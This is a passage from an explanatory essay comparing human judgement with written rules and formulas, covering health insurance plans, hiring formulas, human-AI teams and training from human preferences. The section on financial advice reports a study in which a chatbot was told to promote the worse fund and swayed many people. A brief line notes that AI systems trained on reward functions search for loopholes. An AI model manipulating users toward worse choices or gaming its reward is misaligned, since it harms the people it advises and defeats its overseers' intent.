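Ties remain a large source of disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of AI answers, and the researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, 63 per cent of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who preferred one answer. When two people both picked a side, they agreed well, averaging 0.68 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These people disagreed less about which answer was better than about whether the difference was worth mentioning, and distinction bias would mislead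 them about whether it was.

The size of a preference may matter less when the aim is to rank AI models. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, human annotators could rate one answer "much better" or "slightly better" than another. Counting both as wins did not change the ranking of the models.

The same annotators first scored each answer from 1 to 5, but they had both answers available, so these scores came from joint evaluation. In the human evaluation in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people also gave separate scores to two texts while seeing both, along with a list of the requirements. The paper calls this pointwise evaluation, a common name for scoring answers individually. In Hsee's terms, though, it was joint evaluation, because the judges could compare the texts, like the students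 who priced both dictionaries. Even if scores collected this way agree with rankings, people might score an answer differently if they saw it alone.

Training can make separate scores more informative. *DARC* (2026) uses both scores from 0 to 10 and choices between pairs. Its human annotators first scored a shared set of examples and received feedback, which gave them a common idea of what a good or bad answer looks like, much as the distortion range did for the CD players. Whoever picks the examples therefore influences what counts as good.

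Average scores can hide differences in taste. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that people often prefer different answers to an open-ended question, though the answers' average ratings are similar. It also found that AI judges' ratings matched people's less well when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. These judges included reward models, which are trained on human judgements to predict which output people would prefer. An AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for the family when the choice is between two good weeks that suit different tastes.

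The family could judge both ways. They could compare two itineraries to find out what each leaves out, then read the cheaper one alone, as a description of the week they are going to have. If it still appeals to them, a difference that looked large in the comparison may not be worth paying for.

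## Health plans: choosing an option that is worse in every outcome

It is usually hard to prove that someone has chosen badly. A student who prefers the neater dictionary may mind a torn cover, and one who rejects an odd-looking drone may know something about repairs. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying menus with a dominated option, which is never better than another option on the menu and is sometimes or always worse.

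Health insurance in the United States provides such menus. An insured employee pays a premium, a fixed amount that is the same however healthy or ill they are. The deductible is what the employee must pay towards the year's medical bills before the insurer starts to contribute. After that, the employee usually pays a share of further bills, up to a yearly maximum. Plans with a lower deductible leave the employee with less to pay when they are ill, but usually have a higher premium.

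*Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2015) studies a large US company that let employees put together their own health plan. Employees chose a deductible, a yearly maximum on their own spending, a share of the bills and a fee for doctor visits, for a total of 48 possible plans. All 48 came from the same insurer and gave access to the same care, so they differed only in what employees paid and when.

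Thirty-six per cent of employees chose the $500 deductible. They paid about $625 a year more in premiums than they would have for the same plan with a $1,000 deductible. The table shows what they received in return.

| Medical bills in the year | Extra premium | Saved by the lower deductible | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $625 | $0 | $625 |
| Average across employees | $625 | $230 | $395 |
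| Large | $625 | at most $500 | at least $125 |

People normally accept that insurance will lose them money in most years because it protects them in a bad one. Here, the plan with the lower deductible cost them more overall even in a bad year. Neither caution nor an expectation of falling ill can justify choosing it, so this menu is an unusually strong test of whether people can choose well.

Of the 36 plans with a deductible below $1,000, 35 were dominated in this way, and 61 per cent of employees chose a dominated plan. Someone picking at random from all 48 plans would have had a 73 per cent chance of choosing a dominated one, so the employees did only somewhat better than chance. On average, those in dominated plans could have saved $373 a year. The version of the study published in 2017, which covers 23,894 employees, puts the excess cost at 24 per cent of the premium. Low-income employees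 were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and most people did not change plans the following year.

Tax explains part of the result, because employees pay premiums out of untaxed income. Someone with a tax rate of 20 per cent gives up only $500 of take-home pay for a $625 premium, and so could break even in a year with high medical bills. Allowing for this lowers the share in dominated plans from 61 to 55 per cent. Some employees may also have preferred a steady deduction from their pay to an unexpected bill. Bhargava and colleagues cannot rule this out, but $625 is a lot to pay to avoid bills that average $230 and never exceed $500.

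The company's website is a more serious complication. Employees picked one feature after another and saw the price only when the plan was complete. To find out what a different deductible would cost, they had to build a second plan. Anyone who stopped after the first plan had to judge its premium without another to compare it with, which is hard to do.

### Four plans and a lesson in insurance

To tell the possible explanations apart, Bhargava and colleagues ran online experiments in which thousands of US adults made hypothetical choices from simpler menus with similar prices. They first reduced the number of plans and features and made the plans easier to compare, which helped only modestly. Even with four plans that differed only in deductible and price, a majority chose a dominated one. A long menu and an awkward website therefore cannot be the main explanation.

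Most people did not expect a menu to include plans of poor value, so another possibility was that they saw no reason to look closely. But when the researchers told people how much money was at stake, their choices improved very little.

Understanding of insurance mattered more. Most people could not explain terms such as "deductible" or work out how they affected the total cost, and the people who understood the least made the worst choices. Teaching people how insurance works while they were choosing a plan significantly improved their choices, but even with the strongest help the researchers offered, nearly 30 per cent still chose a dominated plan.

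In a final experiment, Bhargava and colleagues varied the prices and asked people how healthy they were. Prices had a modest effect on which plan people chose, but how healthy people thought they were strongly predicted their choice. Less healthy people chose more generous cover even when it was so expensive that the plan was worse than another in every outcome. The researchers conclude that people use a rule of thumb in which they guess which plans are generous, consider whether they are healthier or sicker than others, and match the plan to their health without comparing what the plans are worth.

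The rule works well enough if generous plans are reasonably priced, but when many people follow it, they can push the price up. Suppose employees who choose a lower deductible have medical bills $1,500 higher on average, because more of them are ill. If their employer passes on half of the difference, they pay $750 more in premiums for a deductible that may be only $500 lower. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, present evidence that employers do pass on such differences. Using a survey of firms that offered both a high-deductible and a lower-deductible plan, they estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates across a wide range of medical needs at about half of the firms, typically saving the employee more than $500 a year.

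### Mistakes, or tastes that the data leave out

When plans differ in more than money, an apparent mistake may have another explanation. In *When Less is More*, Abaluck and Gruber (2022) recount a long dispute, to which they are a party, over the private drug plans offered through Medicare, the public insurance programme for elderly and disabled Americans. Most people in the programme can choose from more than 40 of these plans. In 2011, Abaluck and Gruber concluded that most could have found a plan that was both cheaper and less risky.

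Critics including Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers replied that the result depends on how analysts treat plan features missing from the data. For example, someone may pay $100 more for an insurer that answers the telephone promptly. If the data contain only premiums and bills, this looks like a $100 mistake. Analysts can tell from the data that people favour a plan for reasons other than its cost, but they have to make an assumption about whether those reasons are good. Ketcham and others also found that people overspent less as they gained experience, while Abaluck and Gruber found no such improvement in data they consider better.

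This objection limits how far one can generalise from the study of the company, but it does not affect the study itself, because every plan had the same insurer and the same doctors. The Lisbon family would be making a mistake if they paid €40 more for the same flat, on the same terms, on a different booking site. But if they pay the extra €40 for one of two similar flats, they may have noticed something about the street that an AI comparing prices has missed.

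### Removing plans or explaining them

Abaluck and Gruber's later work on school employees in Oregon tests whether shorter menus or better information lead to better choices. The state negotiated between 9 and 13 plans, and each of about 240 school districts chose which to offer. The study avoids the objection about unrecorded features by comparing only the largest insurer's plans, which had the same customer service and almost always the same doctors. Prices were the same across the state, so a district could not change them by offering more or fewer plans.

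Most of these employees had only two to four such plans to choose from, but fewer than half took the one with the lowest total cost (the premium plus their own share of the bills). On average they could have saved just over $500 a year. The next table shows how costs changed when a district's menu grew, compared with a menu of two plans, after adjusting for differences in employees' medical spending.

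| Plans on the menu | Extra total cost | Extra cost compared with the best plan available |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $105 | $264 |
| 4 | $128 | $408 |
| 5 | $302 | $437 |
| 6 | $224 | $567 |
| 7 | $450 | $742 |

The middle column is stronger evidence of harm than the last, since it shows that people with longer menus paid more. The last column could rise just because the best plan on a longer menu is better. In 2012 the state lifted a limit of four plans per district, and the average menu grew from 3.5 to 5.4 plans. Abaluck and Gruber estimate that this cost employees about $157 a year each.

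Abaluck and Gruber found that employees with longer menus paid more because the additional plans were worse, not because of the choice overload that psychologists have sought in the laboratory. They estimated how people choose from menus of each size, including how much weight people give to premiums, deductibles and the plan they already have. They then applied each of these ways of choosing to the same set of menus. People would pay $2,785 a year if they chose the way employees with two plans do, and $2,790 if they chose the way employees with seven do, so employees were about equally bad at choosing whatever the length of the menu.

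The simple model of choosing the best-looking of *n* options assumes that every option comes from the same distribution. That assumption failed in Oregon because the officials who managed districts' benefits tended to leave out expensive plans. Districts were 10 percentage points less likely to offer a plan when its average cost was $1,000 higher. Removing plans at random would not have helped, as Abaluck and Gruber had found in earlier work on Medicare.

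Removing plans can hurt some employees if their needs differ, since a plan that is bad for most may be right for a few. In Oregon this harm was small, partly because employees did little to match plans to their own expected bills. But the officials who chose the plans also seem to have had the employees' interests at heart. On a public insurance exchange, nobody narrows the options on buyers' behalf, and insurers can profit from plans that look cheaper than they are. An AI that decides which five itineraries a family will see has the same power as the Oregon officials. Whether the short list helps the family depends on how well the AI chooses, and the family cannot see what it left out.

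Offering employees fewer plans helped them more than giving them better information. *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2016) reports a randomised trial of software that recommended plans to Oregon's school employees. The software had little effect on their choices. Many people did not use it or did not follow its advice, and some of the advice was poor. People were more likely to follow the better recommendations, so they had some ability to judge the advice.

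Habit also makes information less effective. When their old plan was still available, 71 per cent of employees kept it. Those who switched usually moved one or two places down the insurer's list, to a similar plan with a lower premium, whether or not this saved them money overall. Abaluck and Gruber used these patterns to simulate both remedies. Removing the two worst plans in each district would save the average employee $245 a year. Information good enough to save new employees about the same amount would save existing employees only $175. The simulation assumes that information does not weaken habits. This favours removing plans, but the disappointing trial gives the assumption some support.

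Giving the information to a professional may work better. Gruber, Handel and colleagues (*Managing Intelligence*, 2020) studied insurance agents who helped people choose Medicare plans. Before the agents had an AI tool, their choices showed the same inconsistencies as consumers' choices. According to Abaluck and Gruber, the tool cut new customers' missed savings by 22 per cent.

### Saying "lowest total cost"

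All these remedies leave a person to pick from a list. An employee could instead write "lowest total cost" and have a calculator choose the plan. At the company that Bhargava and colleagues studied, a calculator could have discarded the 35 dominated plans without any information about the employee's health. It would have needed a forecast of medical bills to choose among the rest, but even a rough one would have helped. Most employees would have done better if the company had put everyone in the plan with the lowest expected cost.

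In Oregon, giving everyone the plan on their menu with the lowest average cost in their district would save $332 per person. Giving each person the cheapest plan for their own expected bills would save $537, but this requires medical records and a lot of arithmetic. A calculator can do the arithmetic easily, while people are poor at combining several attributes into one judgement.

If 61 per cent of employees choose a dominated plan and lose $373 a year on average, choosing for oneself has an expected loss of about $228 a year, plus the time it takes. A three-word instruction takes almost no time to write, so under the accounting rule from the start, specification is better unless the instruction itself leads to an equally large loss. This could happen to someone with no savings who would struggle to pay a $1,000 bill in January. That person would need to add a second instruction, such as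 a limit on the largest bill they could face.

This reverses the lottery result, where people's choices were a slightly better guide than their prompts. In the lottery experiment, a person's later choices counted as correct. Health plan choices can be checked against an outside standard, because employees who want to spend less can be wrong about which plan costs less. An AI that learned from their past choices would infer that they are willing to pay $625 to avoid a loss of at most $500, and would keep buying them dominated plans.

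Some attitudes to insurance are harder to put into words. In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), language models chose health plans on behalf of people with a given attitude to risk. The models matched a moderate attitude worst, and GPT-5 did about as well as the older GPT-4. The study suggests that language itself may be the cause, since a moderate attitude is hard to describe without words that also fit the extremes. "Lowest total cost" is an unusually easy instruction to write and follow because it names one end of a scale.

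### An AI that recommends the worse fund

A person who asks an AI for advice and then decides falls between choosing alone and delegating. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured how well people choose in this position. Participants first decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to invest in each of six rounds. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3 per cent of the final value.

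Someone who invests *x* units a round ends up with the index's growth multiplied by

(*x* − 2) × 0.91 with fund A, or (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with fund B

For 45 units, A comes to 39.1 and B to 37.8, so A is better. For 100 units, A comes to 89.2 and B to 91.2, so B is better. B becomes the better fund at 67 units. Both funds grow with the same index, so whichever is worse for a given amount is worse whatever the market does.

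Without advice, 64 per cent of people overall chose the better fund, but most people chose B whichever fund was better. When B was better, 88 per cent chose it, and when A was better, 72 per cent still chose B. Many people probably used another rule of thumb and just looked for the lower percentage fee.

Other participants could exchange messages with an adviser before choosing. The adviser was either a person or a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and the researchers randomly assigned the adviser to promote the better or the worse fund. Human advisers earned a commission if they succeeded.

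| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| AI chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Untrained person | 80% | 49% |
| Financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot was equally persuasive whether or not people knew that a bank might profit from their choice. Most people for whom fund B was better chose it when deciding on their own, but only 48 per cent did so after a chatbot had argued for fund A. They could see both funds' fees, so a fairly short calculation would have shown that the advice was bad.

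When the researchers asked the same model which fund was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99 per cent of the time. People who made the final decision themselves did worse, even when the chatbot argued for the better fund, but their judgement gave them some protection when it argued for the worse one. On these figures, following the chatbot blindly gives better results than deciding after talking to it, as these participants did, unless it promotes the worse fund more than about 27 per cent of the time. Investors are unlikely to know that percentage, so the case for delegating depends on evidence about the AI's honesty that they cannot get by talking to it.

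People give less weight to a recommendation when they have already made a choice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw an aggressive or a conservative recommendation written by an AI and could revise their choice. Although 81 per cent made changes, only about 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios.

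Unlike the two funds, these recommendations included no clearly better option. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in the Sharpe ratio, which measures the return above a safe investment for each unit of risk, but the groups did differ in how much risk they took. Because the researchers had assigned the recommendations at random, chance partly determined whether people ended up with a riskier or a safer pension.

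## Hiring and admissions: when a written rule beats case-by-case judgement

Nobody can calculate which applicant will do well in a job, so employers and universities tend to have experienced people read each file and judge the applicant as a whole. Yet in roughly nine comparisons out of ten, a simple formula has been at least as accurate as experts at predicting how people turn out. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that judging is easier than specifying, because a formula is a specification. Someone decides in advance which facts count and by how much, and nobody then judges the individual case.

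The psychologist Paul Meehl made the argument famous in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. As Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl asked the narrow question of whether an expert or a formula is more accurate, over many cases, at predicting which of a few outcomes will follow, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. Both receive the same information about the person. The expert may combine it in any way, while the formula combines it the same way every time.

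The earliest study Meehl found is from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men on parole in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess also compared predictions based on a cut-off of ten points with those of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the points. When they expected a violation, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the points. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the points gave a prediction for everyone.

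Later reviews found the same pattern. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 comparisons between experts and formulas in health and behaviour. By Recht's summary, the formula was clearly more accurate in 46 per cent, about as accurate as the expert in 48 per cent, and clearly less accurate in under 6 per cent. In a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, experts were more accurate in 10 per cent of 48 comparisons.

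### The same files, combined in two ways

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies of hiring and admissions. In each study, a formula and human judges used much the same information, such as test scores and interviews, to predict the same outcome. The table shows how strongly the formulas' and the judges' predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

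| Outcome | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Job training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Weights fitted to one group predict a little less well for the next. The strictest estimate allows for this, and it removes the formula's lead for two of the five outcomes. The figures for training come from only 188 people. Judges also predicted better than the formula in some individual samples. In one group of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later success, compared with 0.54 for the formula. But judges did not lead on any outcome overall, even though in many of the studies they had more information about the applicants than the formula used.

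The gap for job performance matters in practice. These correlations correspond to *r* in the model of choosing the best-looking of *n* options. An employer who uses the formula to pick one of six applicants can expect someone 0.56 standard deviations better than average (0.44 × 1.27). An employer who judges holistically would need 24 applicants to do about as well (0.28 × 1.95, or 0.55).

### Knowing what matters and adding it up

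Dawes (1979) explains the result in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. People are good at naming the facts that matter and knowing whether each one counts for or against, but they are bad at combining them. In one study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

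Combining facts about an applicant is hard partly because they come in different units. If one applicant has a higher test score and another has better grades, a reader has to decide how many test points make up for a few tenths of a grade point. A formula avoids this by measuring each score in standard deviations from its average.

Suppose Clara and David apply for the same place, and one judge reads both files. The judge usually gives equal weight to the test, the grades and the letters of recommendation. But when an unremarkable letter draws the judge's attention, the judge gives the letters half the weight and the test and grades a quarter each.

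| Applicant | Test | Grades | Letters | Score with equal weights | Score with half the weight on letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| David | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Clara wins under either set of weights. But if the judge notices the dull letter only in Clara's file, she scores 0.53 to David's 0.60, and David gets the place even though he is the dominated option.

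The average damage from wandering weights is easy to work out if the three scores are uncorrelated and matter equally. Let each of the judge's weights average 1, and let it vary from case to case with a standard deviation of *s*. Then

judge's correlation with the outcome = formula's correlation ÷ √(1 + *s*²)

With *s* = 0.5, a formula's correlation of 0.44 falls to 0.39 for the judge. Kuncel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28, which would require an *s* of about 1.2. The judge would then count a good score against the applicant about one time in five. Few judges can be that erratic, so they probably make other mistakes too, such as reacting to details irrelevant to the job.

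Choosing the right weights matters less than keeping them constant. At the University of Oregon, the psychology department's admissions committee rated applicants, and faculty members rated the same students some years later. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, though for just 23 students. Among 111 students, an equal-weight sum of test score, grades and the selectivity of their previous college had a correlation of 0.48 with the later faculty ratings. Weights fitted to past students reached only 0.38 when applied to new ones, because fitted weights are unreliable unless there are at least 15 or 20 people for every variable. Different weights also tend to produce similar rankings. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.80.

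This makes a brief easier to write. The family going to Lisbon does not need to work out whether quiet matters 1.5 or 2 times as much as price. It can list what matters and ask the AI to count everything equally. In the email study, equal weights did slightly better than people's own rankings. But adding up scores lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a low price could outweigh stairs that the grandmother cannot climb. The family should first rule out hotels with such stairs.

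Specifying what people want can also settle an argument about which option to choose. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and opponents said that these caused worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points: stopping an attacker, causing serious injury and endangering bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The bullet with the best overall score was better at stopping people than the one in use and less likely to injure them, and every side accepted it. Denver was a favourable case, since any sensible weights would have led to one of just eight bullets. Each of the others was dominated, meaning that another bullet was at least as good on every point and better on at least one.

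### A formula made from the judge's own decisions

A formula can be derived from experts' own judgements, so nobody has to write it by hand. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced the ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's correlated 0.31. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on in 25 of the 29 cases, and equally often when Goldberg built it from half the patients and tested it on the other half.

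A model can beat the person it copies because people are inconsistent. They get tired or distracted and rate the same profile differently on different days. A simplified form of Goldberg's equation shows what is at stake:

judge's correlation with the diagnosis = *m* × *R* + *b*

Here *m* is the model's correlation with the diagnosis, *R* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's, and *b* is the contribution of anything useful the judge noticed that the model missed. On average, *m* was 0.31 and *R* was 0.77, which multiply to 0.24, and *b* added about 0.04. Replacing a psychologist with the model loses *b*, but *m* is no longer multiplied by *R*. The psychologists' inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than their insight beyond their own formula raised it.

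To test whether the judges' particular weights mattered, Dawes compared these models with formulas whose weights were random except that each had the correct sign, positive or negative.

| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
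| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the models or better. So the part of a judge's policy worth keeping may be little more than knowing whether each fact counts for or against an applicant.

Goldberg's result fits Ellis and Huang's finding that lottery choices convey preferences slightly better than prompts do. The AI in that experiment inferred a policy from 13 choices and applied it to new ones, so the choices were a way of specifying a rule. A person's decisions can be a good basis for a rule even when the person is too inconsistent to make the next hundred decisions well. The family could choose between a few pairs of hotels and let the AI apply the pattern to the other 200.

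A model of a person's judgements removes their random mistakes but keeps the ones they make every time, such as paying too much for a low deductible. Averaging several people's judgements also removes random mistakes, but all of them have to read every file. In Goldberg's data, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model, and modelling this average did not improve it.

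### Broken legs and missing facts

Meehl raised the best-known objection himself. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will predict that he stays at home. The formula will be wrong because nobody thought to include broken legs.

Meehl accepted that people can notice such things but wanted to count how often they are right. Someone who overrules the formula whenever a case seems special gains accuracy on the real exceptions but loses it on the false alarms. According to Kuncel and colleagues, earlier research generally found that judges' insights beyond the formula added almost nothing to their accuracy. Dawes points out that exceptions also hurt other applicants, because admitting a low scorer for a special talent means rejecting a higher scorer, who might have an equally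 impressive talent that nobody looked for.

Recht argues that the contest is rigged, since a formula wins almost by definition when the score is an average. If 100 prisoners have identical files and 80 of them will keep to the terms of their parole, predicting success for all of them is right 80 times. A judge who uses only those files to pick out 20 supposed violators will be right only 68 times on average (64 successes and 4 violations). The judge can beat the formula only by learning something that is not in the files.

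This explains Meehl's result without undermining it, because an employer who fills hundreds of posts does care about the average. But it also shows that the result applies only when there is a short list of possible outcomes and the facts are in a form a machine can read. Meehl thought expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. "What would be a good week in Lisbon?" is an open-ended question until someone lists possible weeks to choose from.

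The argument is also about the best possible formula, while one in actual use may lack an important variable or be out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they stop working well within years. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about hiring, because what makes a good manager has changed little and a formula still works if its weights are somewhat off. Both can be right, since jobs may change more slowly than patients and treatments.

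A missing variable is a more serious problem for someone writing a brief. Equal weights cannot help if the family forgets to list the stairs. This is a reason to look at some examples before writing the rule, or to have a person score whatever a machine cannot read, such as an interview, and include that score in the formula. Experts are useful for collecting information even where they should not make the final decision.

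### Outcomes that nobody measures, and rules that people learn

Most of these studies predicted grades, diagnoses or supervisors' ratings, because researchers can obtain them. A university may care more about whether its students do important work 20 years later. Dawes replies that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody has explained why the added difficulty should be greater for formulas than for judges. This is fair, but a formula for an outcome that nobody has measured is a guess about which facts matter. Kuncel and colleagues found that the formula's lead was smallest for academic outcomes other than grades, including faculty evaluations and finishing a degree. That group had few students, so the result may mean little.

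Dawes describes a study of 42 couples in which one partner recorded how often they made love and how often they argued. Arguments outnumbered lovemaking in only two of the 30 happy couples, but in all 12 unhappy ones. Subtracting one number from the other is a very crude formula, yet it tracked a couple's happiness, which people might expect to be too personal for any formula to capture.

We have the least evidence about rules that people learn to game. Once applicants know that a formula counts letters of recommendation, they can collect more letters without becoming better students, and the correlation that justified the formula will weaken. Kuncel and colleagues mention a milder reaction, in which applicants who knew their chances avoided law schools for which they were under- or overqualified. Applicants can also game human judges, for example by rehearsing for interviews. But with a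 published formula they know exactly what to aim at, and an AI trained on a hand-written reward function can search for loopholes far more thoroughly than any applicant.

### Overruling an AI's recommendation

Many organisations now let an AI recommend and a person decide, hoping that the person will catch rare but decisive facts that the AI misses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

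Most evaluations can still be positive because of the comparison they use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 reports and counts 121 with favourable results, but the comparison was with people working without AI. A hospital that could let the AI decide also needs to know whether involving a doctor gives better results than the AI alone.

Results depended on the task. When choosing from a fixed set of options, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When creating something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, as there were only 34 such results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something lets the two divide the work, with the person supplying ideas and the AI doing the routine parts. In most of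 the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

It mattered even more who was better to begin with. The combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on three tasks, including these two:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI advice |
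|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who knew birds well could tell when the AI was wrong, but people who could barely recognise a fake review could not, and they overruled good advice. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference across the experiments.

All of these AI systems are now several generations old, so the averages are out of date. The pattern by relative skill may well still hold. If it does, giving a person the final say will start to reduce accuracy in each kind of decision once AI becomes better at it than people.

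In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians who saw an AI's recommended treatment made the optimal decision 56.3 per cent of the time. Always following the recommendation would have produced the optimal decision only 31.8 per cent of the time, so overruling it helped a great deal. Physicians without any AI chose optimally about 43 per cent of the time. The difference between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance, but the order is the same as for the birds, with physicians and AI together first, physicians alone second and the AI alone last.

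Evidence from courts and workplaces is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges followed one risk-scoring tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. In another study, some of the 62 judges were more accurate than the algorithm, perhaps because they made better use of information it lacked. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study of 15 service companies in which managers who overrode a job test's recommendations more often tended to hire worse employees. The review warns against concluding that less discretion is always better.

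Catching errors also requires people to intervene when the algorithm is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, but also a case in which staff tended to override wrong risk scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval.

Fairness is another reason to keep people involved. On the recruitment platform in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer to men and women than the AI's lists, and more deliberation made their lists fairer still. An employer who wants fairer lists could write that requirement into the rule, but only after noticing that the AI's lists fall short.

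The two sides can also be combined without giving either the last word. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Pooled diagnoses from doctors and AI systems were more accurate than those of either group alone, because the two made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. Goldberg got the same benefit from averaging the judgements of 29 psychologists.

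When a person makes the final decision, Kuncel and colleagues recommend writing down the reason for each departure from the formula. An employer who does this for a few hundred applicants can find out which kinds of exception improved on the formula and stop making the others. A family that goes to Lisbon once can't learn this way because it will never have enough exceptions to compare.

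## Robot clips and chatbot answers: training an AI on people's comparisons

An employer can write a formula for hiring because test scores and grades already describe each applicant in numbers. Other goals, such as doing a backflip, are much harder to put into a formula, even when anyone can see whether an attempt succeeded. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by having a person compare short clips of its movements. Developers later trained chatbots in much the same way.

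A person saw about 900 pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. This took less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. The robot they trained with it also did a backflip, but a "less elegant" one.

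On this task, comparing clips took half as long as writing a reward function and produced a better backflip. The test was informal, since the researchers gave the feedback themselves and also judged which backflip was more elegant. The hand-written function is only six lines long and rewards rolling backwards, with bonuses for height and two other quantities. The goal was therefore simple enough to write down, and the hard part was presumably finding out which quantities to reward and by how much.

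The same method worked for other goals that had no ready-made score. It took 800 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in a racing game to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them.

Christiano and colleagues also tried the method on tasks that did have a score, which they hid from the agent. On eight robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real score. Results on seven Atari video games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

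### From clicks to a reward function

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the robot acts and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The second selects pairs of clips of the robot and shows them to the person, who can choose the better clip, call the two equal or say that they cannot be compared. The third fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far. The robot's reward comes from this model, so the person has to judge less than 1 per cent of what the robot does.

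The reward model gives each moment of a clip a score and adds these up to a total, *R*. It then predicts the person's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians developed for ranking things from paired comparisons:

chance that the person prefers A to B = e^*R*(A) ÷ (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

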